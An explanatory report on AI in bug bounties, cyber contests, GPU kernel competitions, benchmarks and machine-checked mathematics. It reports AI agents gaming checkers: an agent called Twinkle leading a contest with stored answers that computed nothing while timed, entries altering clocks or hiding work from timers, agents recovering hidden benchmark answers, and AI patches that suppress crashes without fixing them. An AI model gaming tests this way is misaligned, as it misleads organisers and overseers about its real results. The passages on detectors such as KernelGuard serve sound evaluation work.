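From 26 October, curl asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and to keep only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes. People were already using AI to search the new fixes for mistakes after each release, and he wanted them to do it before the release. The drawback is that attackers also learn of a flaw before users have the fix. He accepted this for minor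 flaws because the team could no longer keep up and reporters rarely understate a flaw's severity.

On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They came from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects and that curl had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The change recommended in that last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

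The scanner was therefore good at finding faults and poor at judging whether they mattered. It had no reward to gain by exaggerating, so money can't be the only reason AI-written reports overstate severity. But the 11 percent confirmed rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 15 percent, because curl had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which can lower the rate even if the reports don't change.

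By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years.

### What caused the recovery

The false reports disappeared within about two months of Stenberg's decision to stop paying. But curl also changed platform twice in that time, and the AI models were improving. Any of these changes could have raised the confirmed rate.

There is good evidence that the models mattered. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The projects included Firefox, which has long paid for reports, so reports could apparently improve even where rewards continued. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", though after four days it was too soon to tell.

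Bad reports can also flood projects that offer no money. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said that such reports had risen by 600 percent at a project that had never offered a bounty. Some people believe a chatbot's claim that they have found a flaw, and others may want the credit.

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google's programme still paid rewards when invalid reports overwhelmed it, months after curl's unpaid programme had recovered. This is weak evidence for ending rewards, because about 85 percent of curl's reports weren't confirmed vulnerabilities either, and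 Google did not say how many of its invalid reports were invented and how many described ordinary bugs.

Many projects improved at once, so better models probably explain most of curl's recovery. Ending the reward may also have driven away some of the worst reporters. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar programmes that did and did not stop paying. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison using Google programmes that had kept their old rewards.

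### Reproducers, reputation, fees and no reward

Other sponsors cut back in 2026. In March, HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had run since 2013, while it reconsidered the incentives. In May, GitHub began giving merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings.

Google had tried a stricter standard of evidence before its October pause. In April it changed its Android and Chrome bounties and said that the best reports contained only a *reproducer* (a file or short program that triggers the flaw) and whatever else staff needed to confirm the flaw. Running a reproducer takes much less time than reading pages of argument. Daniel Andrew, of the security company Intruder, told IT Brew that worthless reports cannot include a good reproducer. Requiring a reproducer might exclude some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, but he thought those flaws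 would usually be less important.

A reproducer is a good first filter if the sponsor runs it, since the fake HTTP/3 report also came with a demonstration. But it shows only that the software misbehaves. All 45 of OSS Scanner's findings came with reproducers, and the maintainers still had to decide which five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that AI now produces good reproducers with a prompt or two, so a reproducer no longer proves that the hunter has done much work.

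Filtering by reputation would shut out too many people. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most reports to projects like curl come from people who have never reported anything to them before. A platform could use hunters' records from other projects, but people new to bug hunting would still have no record.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if it turned out to be real. A hunter would need better than a 50 percent chance of being right to make money. At curl's confirmed rate of 15 percent, the average report would lose its sender $7, so the fee would deter many useful reports along with the bad ones. With a $500 reward instead, the threshold would fall to 2 percent. That would stop people from sending hundreds of nearly hopeless reports, but it would not stop them from sending reports with a one in 20 chance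 of being right. Volunteers who want nothing in return would also have to pay the fee.

Paying nothing is cheapest for the sponsor, but it gives professionals less reason to look for vulnerabilities. curl could probably stop paying and still get reports because it is famous and many people with AI tools were willing to search it for free. A less well-known project might get fewer reports.

None of these measures deals well with duplicates, which can all be real and have perfect reproducers. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that in May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. Maillart and colleagues had recommended recruiting more hunters because each brings different skills, but that argument is weaker if the hunters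 all use the same few models.

### Scoring machines that find and fix flaws

DARPA, which had run the races for driverless vehicles, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for programs that could confirm software flaws and fix them without human help. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Their programs worked for about 143 hours on code from 24 open-source projects, including curl. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

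DARPA had learned from an earlier contest that a scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a 2019 survey, cites a competitor in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge who simulated an entry that did nothing at all and concluded that it would have come third. In the new contest, such an entry would have scored zero. Points depended on how much work a submission would save a software developer, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain:

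| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch (a change to the code that fixes the flaw) | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on an automatic security alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Submissions lost up to half their points with time. The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its program. A team with half its submissions correct lost 6 percent of its points, and one with 40 percent correct lost 13 percent. These figures fit the formula

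accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. On the same formula, a team with curl's 2025 rate of 5 percent would have lost 81 percent of its points. This penalty was much harder to avoid than a ban on HackerOne, because a finalist could not come back under another name.

Penalties for inaccuracy also affected the prizes. Before penalties, the security company Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Less than a third of Theori's patches were accurate, so it lost 16.3 points and finished third with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Theori therefore received $1.5 million instead of the $3 million second prize. Team Atlanta won $4 million with 392.8 points.

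The scores are a less reliable guide to how good the programs were at security. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, attribute most of the gap in scores to programs that broke down. Two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals scored little after the early phases, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A program meant to run unattended should be able to handle this, but a crash is weak evidence of how well it can fix code.

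Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11, which is strong evidence that the programs could do useful work outside the test. DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared it with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the programs look too cheap, since a bounty pays for a confirmed flaw and a competition task might not produce one.

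### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose a program has room for a name of 64 characters but does not check the length, and a bug hunter crashes it with a name of 70. One AI system fixes this by making room for 128 characters. The program still compiles, passes its old tests and survives the 70-character name, but a name of 130 characters will crash it again. Another system makes the program reject every name over 30 characters. This removes the flaw but also rejects legitimate users with longer names, and the tests will miss the problem if they use only short names.

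Both patches meet the criterion because the checker tries only a few of the possible inputs. In the semifinal of DARPA's contest, a team had to supply its own input to show that its patch worked. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's inputs, so a patch that blocked only one attack was more likely to fail. This was a clear improvement, though the tests still missed any attack that no team had found.

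Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measured how often such errors get past automatic checks. The team gave ten AI set-ups the contest's 63 crashes, with up to three attempts at each. A program checked that every patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the original crash. The team then reviewed the patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent of those that had passed were wrong, depending on the set-up.

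Of the 145 wrong patches, 55 changed the program's normal behavior, which was the most common fault. In 38, the AI suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and in 28 it added a safety check that was too weak. The best set-ups correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for an AI system from 2025. Team Atlanta ran each set-up only once, so small differences between them may be luck.

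The password manager company 1Password got much worse results on harder flaws. It chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose fixes required changes in several places, and had two models write 6,480 patches. It excluded 400 in which a model had apparently looked for the existing fix instead of working one out. Of the rest, 26 percent fixed the flaw cleanly, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved. About half left at least one way to attack the program, and a few added a new flaw.

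More than a third of the patches that worked were still fragile. In one case, the program passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often tried to filter out dangerous characters instead. Their filters stopped the known attack, but anyone who found a way around them could still exploit the component.

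The 26 percent figure is not a fair estimate of how AI handles ordinary flaws. 1Password deliberately included misleading instructions in some of its prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent when the information was correct and fell to 15 percent when it was incorrect. The company also acknowledges criticism that its settings may have limited the models' performance. The flaws in Team Atlanta's tests were more varied and less deliberately difficult, and its set-ups could use feedback from failed checks, which may explain much of the difference in results.

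Patches raise the same problem as reports. Each attempt cost 1Password between $2 and $3, but that did not include confirming that the patch closed every route of attack. At a 26 percent success rate, an expert would have to examine about four patches to find one clean fix, which is slow. Running several AI systems can help. When Team Atlanta had another AI choose between competing patches that had all passed the checks, the patches it chose were generally at least as good as those from the best single system. Adding more than about three candidates brought no reliable gain.

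Stenberg of curl said in February that AI-written patches were never good. By November, a few of the patches that came with OSS Scanner's findings were almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human work, and 11 of the bugs the scanner had reported had not yet been fixed.

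## AI agents as contestants, 2025 and 2026

DARPA designed its cyber contest for programs that worked alone. By 2026, AI agents were also writing entries for ordinary programming contests, usually with a person directing them. A *coding agent* is a language model that can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. It can repeat this hundreds of times a day, so it does well in contests where a checker quickly returns a precise score.

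### Racing kernels

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU) and does one large calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. AI companies run the same kernels repeatedly, so faster ones save them money. In a kernel contest, the checker compares each entry's output with that of a trusted reference program, and the fastest entry that passes wins.

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, runs contests like this on a platform called KernelBot. The platform opened in March 2025 and received over 25,000 submissions in its first two contests, according to *KernelBot*. It publishes all the entries afterwards for other programmers to use. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a $1.1 million prize pool for making language models run faster on the company's chips.

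Agents have done very well in these contests. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, won a kernel contest at the MLSys conference and says that agents wrote every line it submitted. Agents also submit far more entries than a person would. *Auto-research with codex*, by sankalp, describes making over 1,500 submissions in 14 days to another GPU MODE contest with OpenAI's coding agent. The organisers allowed this as long as solvers spaced out their submissions, though the contest ran out of computing credit at one point.

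### What the timers missed

An entry can pass the correctness test and still cheat on its time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of kernels written by AI agents, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for exploiting the checker. These were the four most common types:

| Exploit | What the checker failed to measure | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with shorter, less precise numbers than the task requires | The precision of the working, as opposed to the format of the answer | 6.4% |
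| Altering the measurement | The real time, because the entry could change the clock | 3.3% |
| Hiding work from the timer | Work in a queue on the chip that the timer did not watch | 2.5% |
| Reusing stored answers | Whether the entry did the calculation while the clock was running | 1.6% |

Altering the clock is tampering, but using less precise numbers may be innocent. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an entry meets the criterion if its answers stay within the permitted error. Some of the AMD problems in KernelBot's released data even require four-bit numbers. Organisers who want full precision have to say so and test for it.

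An entry may also pass the work to an existing library instead of doing it in a new kernel. The checker then times the right calculation but doesn't check which program did it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of kernels for another kind of AI chip, gives credit for speed only if the checker detects the submitted kernel running.

In mid-2026, an AI agent called Twinkle briefly led a GPU MODE contest with an entry that used stored answers. The task was eigendecomposition, which breaks a square matrix (a table of numbers) into simpler parts. According to *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle's account on its owner's blog, the agent had spent days on legitimate methods, the best of which took 29.9 milliseconds. It then submitted the entry with stored answers, which took 1.2 milliseconds, when second place stood at 7.1.

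The checker ran each entry once untimed to confirm its answers, then timed it on the same matrices. The agent's entry saved the answers from the untimed run and looked them up during the timed one. Its answers were all correct, but it computed no eigendecompositions while the clock was running. The entry also recognised each matrix by only 256 of its numbers, so it could have returned the wrong answer if two matrices had matched in those places, but the checker never tested such a pair.

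The contest was for programs that do the calculation each time, though storing answers would be sensible in a service whose customers often send the same matrix twice. By mid-July the entry was no longer in the ranking. The owner's remaining entry took 40 milliseconds and ranked 27th.

Twinkle recommends giving the entry a new matrix for every timed run. If the checker times the same matrix twice, the entry can store the answer the first time, even if the matrices are secret. This is a good repair because it makes stored answers useless, so nobody has to search the code for them. It is also easy to repeat, since a program can generate new matrices, whereas DARPA had to find a new desert route.

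GPU MODE (2026) describes a less obvious exploit by another agent. The checker timed 15 jobs and divided the total by 15. In one test case, a job took about 18.8 microseconds on its own, but the entry ran all 15 together in 72.5, so each appeared to take 4.8 and the entry looked 3.9 times faster. Most of a small job's time is spent starting the kernel. The entry saved time mainly by starting it once instead of 15 times, which would not help someone who needed one result at a time.

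The entry used this method only where the savings were worthwhile. In the case with the heaviest arithmetic, grouping the jobs would have saved only about 8 percent, so the entry did them separately.

Timings can also be inaccurate when nobody cheats. Midway through one NVIDIA contest, measurements on the original machines became unreliable, and the organisers opened a second leaderboard on different hardware. When a few percent separates the leaders, a faulty machine could change the winner as easily as an exploit could.

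### KernelGuard

The code for KernelBot's checker is public, so any agent can study it for weaknesses. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes a system that looks for exploits in three ways.

Fixed rules, initially written by experts, search the submitted code for known tricks. A second test compares the reported time with a floor set by the hardware's physical limits. For example, a kernel that has to read 4 gigabytes of data on a chip that can move 8 terabytes a second needs at least half a millisecond, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be false. The floor has to be low enough to let every honest entry through, so it misses modest cheating. If honest kernels take 3 milliseconds, an exploit that reports 1 millisecond will pass.

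The last part is an AI judge, a language model that can use tools to investigate a submission. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, the finding becomes a new fixed rule. A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run again, whereas sending all 182,798 submissions in the study to the judge would cost about $18,000 at a hypothetical ten cents a verdict. People can also read and check the rule that rejected an entry.

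Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard over 32 days in three AMD contests. Hacks made up 3.45 percent of submissions before they added it (4,889 of 141,800) and 0.37 percent afterwards (152 of 40,998). At the old rate, the later submissions would have included about 1,400 hacks.

That is a large fall, but the count includes only detected hacks. Suppose 3 percent of submissions are hacks and the detector catches them all. If the agents then switch to an exploit that the detector misses nine times out of ten, the recorded share falls to 0.3 percent even though the agents cheat as often as before. Agents that read their rejections and try again are likely to make this kind of switch.

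A solver's agent can also practise against *KernelGuard*, a rule-based detector that SinatrasC publishes as free software, by running its own copy and revising an entry until it passes. *CANN Bench* publishes the principles behind its defences but keeps the details of what triggers them secret. This makes practice harder, but it also makes it harder for solvers to challenge a wrongful rejection.

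The study counted submissions, not solvers. At sankalp's rate, four solvers could have sent all 4,889 of the earlier hacks in two weeks. If so few solvers had sent them and then given up or run out of ideas, the share of hacks would have fallen sharply even if nobody else had changed their behaviour. A comparison contest without KernelGuard would help to rule out this explanation.

Some of the submissions flagged as hacks may also have been honest. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* reports false alarms from a language model used to detect cheating in a kernel challenge from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. If KernelGuard wrongly flagged one honest submission in 1,000, about 41 of the 152 later hacks would be false alarms. The free version has a stricter setting that catches more exploits but would probably also flag more honest submissions.

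The most useful extra evidence would come from experts reading a random sample of the entries that KernelGuard accepted. If they read 300 and found no hacks, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of accepted entries were hacks. They would have to read about 800 to lower that limit to 0.37 percent. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) similarly searched for surviving hacks, but with AI judges. After correcting the speed comparison and adding hidden tests, it had two language models review kernels independently, and the audit confirmed six exploits that had passed.

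KernelGuard probably blocked many crude exploits, which is worthwhile even if some solvers moved on to better ones. But where organisers can make an exploit impossible, they should do that first. For example, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes kernels that had passed correctness tests by picking up the reference program's answers, which were still in the chip's memory. The paper's checker keeps that memory occupied until the test is over, so kernels cannot pick up the answers. The agents also get instructions to write genuine kernels, but the paper does not count these as enforcement.

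### Parameter Golf

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, solvers had up to ten minutes on eight powerful GPUs to train a small language model. The finished model and its code had to fit into 16 MB. The winner was the model that best predicted text it had not trained on. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. *Codex CLI for ML Research* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the contest to March and April 2026.

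The size limit is easy to check and hard to get around. A 16 MB model can hold about 8 million learned numbers at 16 bits each, or about 32 million at 4 bits each. Several of the best entries therefore came from better compression, which is useful to reward if the sponsor wants good small models.

The score was harder to check. It measured how many bits the model would need, on average, to encode each byte of the test text, so lower was better. A model that needs 1.22 million bits for a million bytes scores 1.22, which was the score of OpenAI's simple baseline. But models read text in chunks of varying length, and the solver's code has to count the bytes in each chunk. If a mistake makes it count 1.1 million bytes instead of a million, the same model scores 1.11. That would have beaten the best entry in the contest's experimental track, which scored 1.12. According to a copy of the contest's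 FAQ hosted by Mintlify, solvers had to prove that their scores were correct, and counting errors would lead to disqualification.

Most solvers said they had used coding agents. Many submissions were small changes to the leading entries, which spread both good and bad ideas quickly. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it. An agent that chooses entries only by score can keep copying an invalid one until somebody removes it. An exploit that one solver found could therefore spread to many others' submissions, including those of people who did not intend to break the rules.

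At its busiest, the contest received hundreds of submissions a day. OpenAI could not inspect them all by hand and keep the leaderboard up to date, so it built a program, based on its own coding agent, to flag submissions for people to review. Participants made tools that helped newcomers check their entries against the rules. OpenAI still reproduced every result on the main leaderboard itself.

This was a sensible division of work, and it is easier in a contest than in a bug bounty. A contest organiser can safely ignore a submission that would finish 400th, even if it breaks the rules, but a bounty sponsor who ignores a badly written report may miss a serious flaw.

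### Learning during the test

Even after careful inspection, the organisers had to decide whether some methods were fair. One entry kept training its model during the test. It split each document into pieces and trained on each piece only after being scored on predicting it. At the end of each document, it restored the original model.

This was open to a reasonable objection, because the contest allowed ten minutes of training and the model kept learning afterwards. A careless version would also have leaked the answers by letting the model learn from a piece before predicting it.

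OpenAI ruled the method valid. I think that was right on the question of leakage, because the order of the steps meant the model learned only from text it had already tried to predict. This meets the standard that Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich set for a legitimate feature, since a model in real use could also learn from the first page of a document before predicting the second. It is less clear whether the method respected the purpose of the training limit. A sponsor who wanted a small model that never changed after training would have had to ban the method in advance.

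In another entry, the solver compressed a trained model using sample text that the model itself had written. Compression methods often need sample text to work out which of a model's numbers matter most. OpenAI accepted the entry after careful review. Because the model wrote the sample, the sample could not introduce any hidden test text that the model had not already learned.

A program can flag methods like these, but rerunning the entries can't settle whether the methods should be allowed. Both entries would have produced the same scores on a second run. The organisers had to decide what they had meant by a fair test, even though they had set clear size and time limits and a simple score.

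### Replaying old Kaggle contests

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. The agent gets the training data and submits predictions, and the checker compares its score with the original leaderboard to determine whether it would have earned a medal. Using past contests saves researchers from waiting for new ones and gives them a human standard to compare agents with. The comparison is approximate because MLE-bench scores agents on new test sets made from the original data, not on the test sets used for the human contestants.

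Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that an agent could recover the hidden answers for 74 of the 75 contests without solving the task. The number was still 74 after a round of repairs. The audit shows that such cheating is possible, but it does not show that agents usually do it.

A good MLE-bench score is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the researchers also show how the agent got it. Cutting off internet access would help, but some agents need a connection to reach the language model that runs them. Sculley and colleagues had much the same problem testing commercial models at Kaggle.

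The audit's checklist also recommends running an entry that does nothing and investigating any task on which it scores above zero. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the scoring problem in DARPA's 2016 contest. It would miss some weaknesses, such as answers that an agent can look up.

A live contest gives better evidence, because the answers are less likely to be available. In March 2026, three language-model agents helped win one of Kaggle's playground contests, which are mainly for practice. They wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, according to NVIDIA's *Agentic AI / Generative AI*. NVIDIA sells the chips that such agents run on, and agents that "helped" may have had a good deal of human direction, but first place on a hidden test is still a real result.

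Kaggle's daily submission limits restrict how often a solver sees a leaderboard score, but not how many experiments an agent can run on the training data. Suppose an agent tests 850 programs on 2,000 practice cases, and each program has a true accuracy of 80 percent. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring program will get nearly 83 percent by chance. The best of ten such programs would typically score between 81 and 82 percent. An agent's practice scores may therefore be more inflated than a person's, which makes the private leaderboard more important.

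Checking the winner's code also becomes harder. A reviewer would need 1,200 hours to read 600,000 lines at 500 lines an hour. The winning entry presumably used only a fraction of those lines, but BestPetting hid its stolen answers in a human-written program, and nobody noticed for nine months.

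## Mathematics prizes and machine-checked proofs, 2000 to 2026

Few reviewers could read 600,000 lines of an agent's code closely enough to rule out stolen answers. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof that long, whether or not the solver is honest. But the sponsor of the best-known mathematics prizes still relies on human judgement and waits at least two years before paying.

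### The Clay rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Under Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution has to meet four conditions:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute accepts, has published it.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
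3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute alone judges the last two conditions. It may consider the number and quality of papers, conferences and awards related to the solution. If it decides to look more closely, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts. Solvers can't submit work directly or demand reasons for a rejection, and the records normally stay secret for 50 years.

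The rules also cover cases where a conjecture is badly worded and someone disproves it with a counterexample that hardly matters. For example, if a conjecture about all whole numbers failed only for the number 1, mathematicians would exclude 1 and carry on. In such a case, the institute may pay the solver a small award from other funds and keep the million dollars for the corrected problem. The hypothetical hospital could have used a similar rule to reward the team with the "no fracture" program for exposing a flawed criterion.

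One reason to wait is that experts can overlook a mistake in a long proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The institute also wants more than a correct answer. It chose problems that would lead people to new methods. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends an "unhurried" process because the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

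This gives the institute at least as much discretion as the Board of Longitude had. But solvers can read the terms before they start, whereas Harrison learned some of his only after the trial.

### What Lean checks

*From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. A mathematician writes the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Many projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

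If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement as written. It doesn't follow that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

The twin prime conjecture, a famously hard problem, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes it as the statement that for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so a solver can use any prime above N for both. The statement then follows from Euclid's proof, over 2,000 years ago, that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would correctly accept the solver's proof.

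Requiring p and q to be different may not be enough. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 7 − 11 equals 0. If the code limits the gap by writing q − p ≤ 2, a solver can choose p = 11 and q = 7, or any other pair with the larger prime first. Requiring p to be smaller than q fixes both mistakes.

### Misstated Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems and offered cash for solutions to some. A website now collects the problems, and people have been trying AI systems on them. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124.

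Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev responded that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was more careful in a discussion that Nguyễn started with *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). He wanted somebody who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

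Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, believed that the formal statement was faithful to the problem on the website, or even slightly stronger. But Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition, and that without it the problem followed from Brown's criterion, a known result. They can both be right, because Aristotle could prove the problem exactly as it appeared on the website even though that version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended.

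The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. The easy version counts 1 as a power of each number, so the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, such sums produce every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. This list meets that condition throughout. For example, the entries before 16 add up to 26. The harder version leaves out the lowest powers, including 1, so this argument no longer works.

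Tenev's claim was much too strong for such an easy result. Aristotle was still useful, because within hours it exposed a flaw that nobody had noticed.

Misstated problems will probably be overrepresented among early AI successes. Suppose 20 problems on a list of 1,000 are easy because of a mistake in the wording, and an AI system solves 90 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. It will solve about 18 misstated problems and 10 correctly stated ones. Misstated problems will then make up almost two thirds of its solutions, though they are only 2 percent of the list.

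In January 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) described a more substantial result from Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If a solver may choose a = n, both products equal n! × b!, and a + b − n equals b, which can be as large as the solver likes. The problem is interesting only if a and b must stay well below n, as they must in the version the AI systems proved.

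People still had to decide what the result was worth. They searched the literature for earlier work, and Tao observed that the result could be strengthened. A self-described Harmonic employee acknowledged this division of labour in a discussion posted by cod1r, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, saying that a Lean proof leaves no doubt about correctness, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

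For problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This prevented the AI system from replacing the statement with an easier one, though it would not have corrected a mistake by Erdős.

Even a correct disproof can come in stronger and weaker versions. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart:

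n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C

A project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, formalises a disproof by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. It proves that, for every C, some large sets of points exceed the limit. The proof uses only three standard axioms and has no gaps. But the project's description includes a warning that another formal problem requires a stronger result, that the number of pairs grow faster by a fixed power of n. A prize for disproving the conjecture as Erdős wrote it would have to go to the weaker result.

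### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Clay's problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, and a solver can win the prize by proving either answer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had found a breakdown of Navier-Stokes solutions. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, noted that OpenAI announced the result on a call with reporters, while two mathematicians in a dispute with the company had published Lean code for their own related work.

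The proof depends on an asymmetry in the official problem. A solver can choose a smooth outside force when showing that a flow can break down, but must assume there is no outside force when showing that flows always stay smooth. MathWorld reports that OpenAI's construction uses a nonzero force.

Scientific American reported that the proof solves the Navier-Stokes problem as written, but that many experts had imagined a fluid without the force. The method depends so heavily on the force that it may not work without it. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

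A breakdown without an outside force would be a more important discovery. But the published official description included the option of using a force, and removing that option after a solver had used it would be unfair.

The Clay rule for unimportant counterexamples doesn't settle the dispute, because Navier–Stokes is one of two problems for which either answer gets the standard evaluation. The institute could instead decide that the solution doesn't satisfactorily answer the questions in the official description, but it would then have to explain to mathematicians, at least informally, why a result that the description explicitly allows does not count.

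On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would follow its usual process. MathWorld still lists OpenAI's work as a proposed solution. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, the work had still not been verified in early December with the same confidence as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

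OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, but the Clay rules don't require anybody to claim it. The two-year wait begins when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof. A Lean file alone doesn't start the wait, however many people check it.

OpenAI has also announced an AI-generated solution to part of another Clay problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. A full solution requires both a rigorous construction of a quantum theory and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. MathWorld reports that outside experts assessed the Lean code in November and found a construction that meets a standard set of requirements for such theories. Nobody has proved the mass gap, so the problem remains unsolved.

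### A statement written before the proof

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

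Without the exception for negative even integers, a solver could disprove the statement by pointing out that the function is zero at −2. Alpöge did not have to write the statement himself, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version for Mathlib more than a year earlier. They also used the library's definitions to prove a known theorem about primes. This is good evidence that the definitions are right, because a badly defined function would probably not have the properties that the theorem requires.

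IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they worked on an exported copy that could not run code. This protected the check from malicious code that Lean source files could contain. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof.

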